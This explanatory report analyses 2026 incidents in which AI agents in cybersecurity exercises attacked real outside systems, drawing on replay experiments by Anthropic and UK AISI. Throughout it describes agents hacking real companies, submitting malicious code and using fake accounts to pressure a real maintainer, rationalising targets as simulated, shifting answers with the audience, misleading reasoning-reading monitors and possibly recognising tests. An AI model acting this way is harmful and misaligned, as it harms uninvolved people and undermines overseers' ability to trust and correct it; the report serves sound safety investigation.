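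Another of the incidents allows a fairer comparison. For part of its run, an internal research model reasoned about whether the internet was real. In its reasoning, it labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while separate copies of the model labelled 66% as real.

Anthropic then restarted the Mythos 5 run from action 58, when the model was still exploring, and from action 67. It made the tool results look more clearly real, made them look more clearly simulated, or left them unchanged, and let the model continue for five turns. At action 67, evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which the model noted that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs in all three conditions. At action 58, it did so in between 74% and 89% of runs, again with no significant difference between conditions.

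This is good evidence against the July explanation. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common. However, a model that notes that its target might be real may still consider this very unlikely, so Anthropic also added a line to a tool result stating outright that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never pursued the upload by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do it.

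The lack of an unambiguous warning is therefore a well-supported cause of the upload. These replays can't show whether the model sincerely discounted everything short of an explicit statement or was willing to accept a risk of real harm. In either case, hints would have no effect and a plain statement would stop the upload.

Asking the model did not resolve this. When Mythos 5 acknowledged some possibility of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the acknowledgement and asserted that the environment was certainly simulated, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without any new evidence. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Since its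 answers changed with the audience and with mild pressure, they are a poor measure of what it believed.

Interpretability tools provided only weak evidence. For 44 of 234 actions where the reasoning described the environment as simulated, a natural language autoencoder described the activations as indicating a real environment.

### A reminder that wears off

In another experiment, Anthropic added a user message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It placed the message at different distances before points where the model had taken harmful actions.

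| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder clearly affects behaviour, because the model never stopped in replays without it. Anthropic suspects that the effect fades because of momentum, a model's tendency to continue what it has been doing. But the model might instead give less weight to any older message. To separate these explanations, an investigator could put three turns of unrelated, harmless work between the reminder and the action. If the model still stopped 90% of the time, momentum from its own attack would be the more likely reason for the decline.

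The model's answers about harm changed over the run in a similar way. Shortly after it committed to the upload, the model acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and to nearly zero after the scaffolding first summarised the history, then rose to about 40% after a second summary. The rise suggests that the answers depended partly on what the summary kept.

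All these replays began after the model had reached the internet, so they cannot explain why it went there.

Language models graded most of the outputs, and Anthropic could not check every grade by hand. It has most confidence in comparisons between conditions. Suppose a grader recognises a share $s$ of harmful actions and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones. If the true rates of harmful action in two conditions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the measured rates differ by

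$$(s-f)(p_1-p_2).$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true fall from 50% to 10% would appear as a smaller fall, from 50% to 18%. This reasoning assumes that the grader has the same error rates in both conditions, but a line stating that a host is real might change how it grades the same action.

### The same open connection, different behaviour

In a third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. The model had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with different additions.

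| What Anthropic added | Replays with actions against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% |
| A user message prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the actions that remained after Anthropic added the banner only read information. The mistaken assumption about permission therefore explains this attack much better than a mistaken belief about reality. Opus 4.7 did not examine that assumption. In replays of key moments, its reasoning questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

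The internal research model had broken into several outside systems before it recognised a company's name and stopped. Reading that transcript alone would suggest that the model stops once it learns that its target is real. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of cases. With a fictional company name in place of the real one, it never stopped. Using the earlier formula and ignoring sampling error, the probability that recognising a real company was necessary for stopping is at least

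$$\frac{0.055 - 0}{0.055} = 1.$$

Recognition was necessary for the model to stop but rarely enough, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If the chances were closely linked, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

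Anthropic also wrote the opening of the model's next piece of reasoning. The model stopped in every replay when this opening described the environment as real, and in none when it described the environment as simulated. A neutral opening, used as a placebo, raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so the 100% rate for the "real" opening should be compared with 14%.

Giving the model a way to end the task also had a large effect. The model's original target had gone offline partway through the exercise. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task with a command, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. In replays from the point where the target went offline, the model always quit within four turns. In replays from its later deliberation about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The lack of an exit is a well-supported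 contributing cause, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the command from that of the promise not to penalise the model.

### Access, behaviour and training

The incidents had causes at several levels. The immediate cause was the misconfigured internet connection. Establishing this doesn't require a replay, because an agent on an isolated network cannot reach outside systems. The lack of safeguards was also a necessary condition. The tests ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in Anthropic's released models, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have stopped the three incidents disclosed in July. The open connection was far from sufficient to cause an attack, since Anthropic found only six runs in which Claude attacked outsiders among the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan.

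Anthropic names two behavioural causes, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, while a reckless model tends to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Recklessness has better support as a cause of the Mythos 5 run. Evidence that changed the model's stated doubts did not change its actions, so its claims about a simulation may have been a by-product of its tendency to continue rather than the reason it continued. Reasoning mattered more for the research model, because changing the opening of its reasoning changed what it did.

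A model's biased reasoning can mislead monitors even when it does not cause the attack. Anthropic tested new monitoring programs that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic had made the same mistake in July.

Anthropic then looked for a cause in training. It examined its production models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no definitive root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. These examples did not become more common as training went on, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the tasks do not directly reward this behaviour.

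A flat average is fairly weak evidence, because a few tasks could reward biased reasoning without moving the average much. If 1% of tasks rewarded it, and the rate of biased reasoning on those tasks rose from 10% to 60%, the overall rate would rise by only half a percentage point. The tendency could also come from an earlier stage of training.

Anthropic also found in an experiment that adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement in newer models. This is evidence that the remedy helps, but something else in training could still have caused the biased reasoning.

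To identify a source, a developer would have to estimate what would have happened without it. Let $r(D)$ be the rate of biased reasoning in a model trained on the data and tasks $D$, and let $S$ be the part under suspicion. The effect of $S$ is

$$r(D) - r(D \text{ without } S).$$

Retraining without $S$ measures this directly. It takes a lot of compute for a large model, and the developer may need to repeat it, since two training runs on the same data can produce models that behave somewhat differently. An influence estimate is an approximation that takes less compute. It uses the finished model to calculate how giving slightly less weight to a training example would have changed the model's parameters, and therefore its output. These estimates can rank suspicious examples, but they are less reliable for predicting the effect of removing a large set of them. Reinforcement learning adds a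 further difficulty because the model produces much of its own training text, so removing one task also changes what it writes in later tasks.

### AISI's incident

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models made 122 attempts at capture-the-flag exercises in July 2026. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

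Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs were involved in the incident. A tenth run, one of 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. The ten failures were not independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. An analyst who treated the runs as separate would overstate how much they reveal about each model's own tendencies.

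AISI was more cautious in its first report than Anthropic had been in July. It wrote that it could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage of reasoning in which the agent considered GitHub, the website that hosted the project, probably real. The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. The explanation that "the model believed it was in a simulation" does not separate the questions of whether a website is real, whether a person is real and whether either is a permitted target.

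AISI suggested several contributing causes. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside its scope. Agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed, so the error was not necessary for misbehaviour. The error may still have made misbehaviour more likely, and comparing runs with and without it could test this. AISI also mentioned the lack of an explicit ban on using the internet against outsiders, and monitoring that was not designed for the tests.

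Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers monitoring the failure that this incident shares with others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. He points out in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while Anthropic's and Meta's tests were accidentally connected to the internet. Monitoring would not have closed these openings, but it might have stopped the agents sooner.

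UK AISI made repairs before it had a full explanation. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how AISI designs tests. With these in place, AISI resumed most of its evaluations by the start of October, three weeks before it published its analysis of the model's behaviour.

### Rewriting the agent's summary

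AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) introduces AISI's analysis, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments in full.

Järviniemi and colleagues had the run's history summarised up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They added as many as 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the maintainer's account was much older than the exercise, that the maintainer was not an authorised target, and that the attack would affect real people. They let Mythos 5 continue from there for up to 50 turns. Another model simulated the results of Mythos 5's tool calls, so nothing reached the internet.

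Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 replays with the full set of 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25. The Wilson intervals for the attack rate are 87% to 100% without that section and 4% to 30% with it. The three attacks are alarming, but the instruction had a large effect.

The original summary called the maintainers "personas" and described part of the setting as a simulation. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms in every experiment. Mythos 5 still kept attacking, so the misleading words were not necessary for it to continue, though they may have contributed to earlier decisions. Because of the replacement, even the replays without clarifications did not start from exactly what the model saw in the incident.

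Any of several differences between the experiments could explain why these results appear to conflict with Anthropic's, where one plain sentence about a real host stopped Mythos 5 from pursuing its original route. Anthropic put that sentence in a new tool result, when the model was only committing to its plan. AISI put its clarifications in the model's own notes, halfway through an attack, and those notes still included recommendations for continuing. AISI also counted preparations as attacking. Moving the same sentence between a tool result, the notes and a user message would help to separate these explanations.

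Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model about its situation instead of letting it continue the task. With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued attacking when it resumed the task. Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

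That finding depends on which question the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and actions: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Being asked also draws a model's attention to harm, so the experiment shows that the models could reach the right judgement when asked, but not that they had reached it while attacking. In the replays where models attacked, their reasoning explicitly mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model.

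AISI had access to the models' full reasoning. When the researchers used summaries of the reasoning instead, between 15% and 45% of each model's transcripts contained text refusing to continue. They believe these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries. An investigator with only the summaries could conclude that the agent had refused a task and then carried on with it.

### Motivated reasoning as a cause

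Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, favouring conclusions that would let it complete the task acceptably. They compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In one, which appeared in 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for Claude in the maintainer's project as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent or an invented person. This argument is invalid because human programmers who use Claude have such files too.

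The researchers suspect a motive for two main reasons. Mythos 5 made these invalid arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general lack of ability does not explain them. Every invalid argument also supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

The second reason gives less support for a motive than it appears to. The maintainer was real, so good evidence was available for that conclusion, and a model that concluded otherwise had to rely on something else. Invalid arguments would therefore tend to point towards a simulation even without a motive. A better test would reverse the incentive in an exercise that permitted attacks only on real systems under the tester's control. If Mythos 5 then started giving poor reasons for considering its targets real, the case for a motive would be much stronger.

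In another experiment, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the replays with 16 clarifications. The longer the attack went on, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. But in 18 of 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the new evidence from the tool results counted against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise, and it judged that the evidence supported a connection in only one. Anthropic had seen a similar drift in a different transcript. Both findings are further evidence that continuing an attack changes what Mythos 5 says about it, but they are not evidence that it knows its statements are wrong.

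One limitation of the replays is that their environment was simulated, so a model that called its tool results fabricated could have been either rationalising or correct. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a simulation in 9% of these replays, so this suspicion probably does not explain the main results. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it suspected a simulation far more often.

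### Why newer models attacked less

AISI also tested eight models on 100 simulated exercises to see whether the July attack was an isolated event. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
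| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Similar rates can have different causes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if attacking were easier. Opus 4.8's rate may be too low because 153 of its 200 runs ran out of context before the planned number of turns. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may not carry over to real systems.

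The low rates for newer Anthropic models could mean that the models were trained better or that they are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two October reports as disagreeing about this. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the newer Claude models were much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and they decline to confidently attribute the improvement to training.

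A rough sensitivity analysis shows how much suspicion would have to explain. Mythos 5 voiced it in 2% of runs. If it never attacked in those runs, it attacked in about $0.60/0.98 \approx 61\%$ of the others. Suppose Mythos 5.1 behaves the same way and differs only in how often it suspects a test. If $e$ is the share of its runs with such suspicion, then

$$0.61\,(1-e) = 0.003,$$

which gives $e \approx 99.5\%$. Suspicion could explain the whole improvement only if it were present in nearly every run and always prevented an attack. That is demanding but not impossible, because models do not voice every suspicion. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, compared with the 2% of runs in which its reasoning had raised the idea. A mixture of better training and greater suspicion seems more likely than either alone,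 but these data do not determine the proportions.

Anthropic's September assessment included a similar simulated exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin, but their rates for the newer models differ so much that neither set predicts how often these models would attack in another setting.

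Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning arrives at whatever conclusion helps complete a task. They call their evidence relatively indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models. AISI and Anthropic have each arranged an independent review by METR. AISI is giving METR transcripts, and Anthropic's agreement also lets METR question employees, who may share confidential information.
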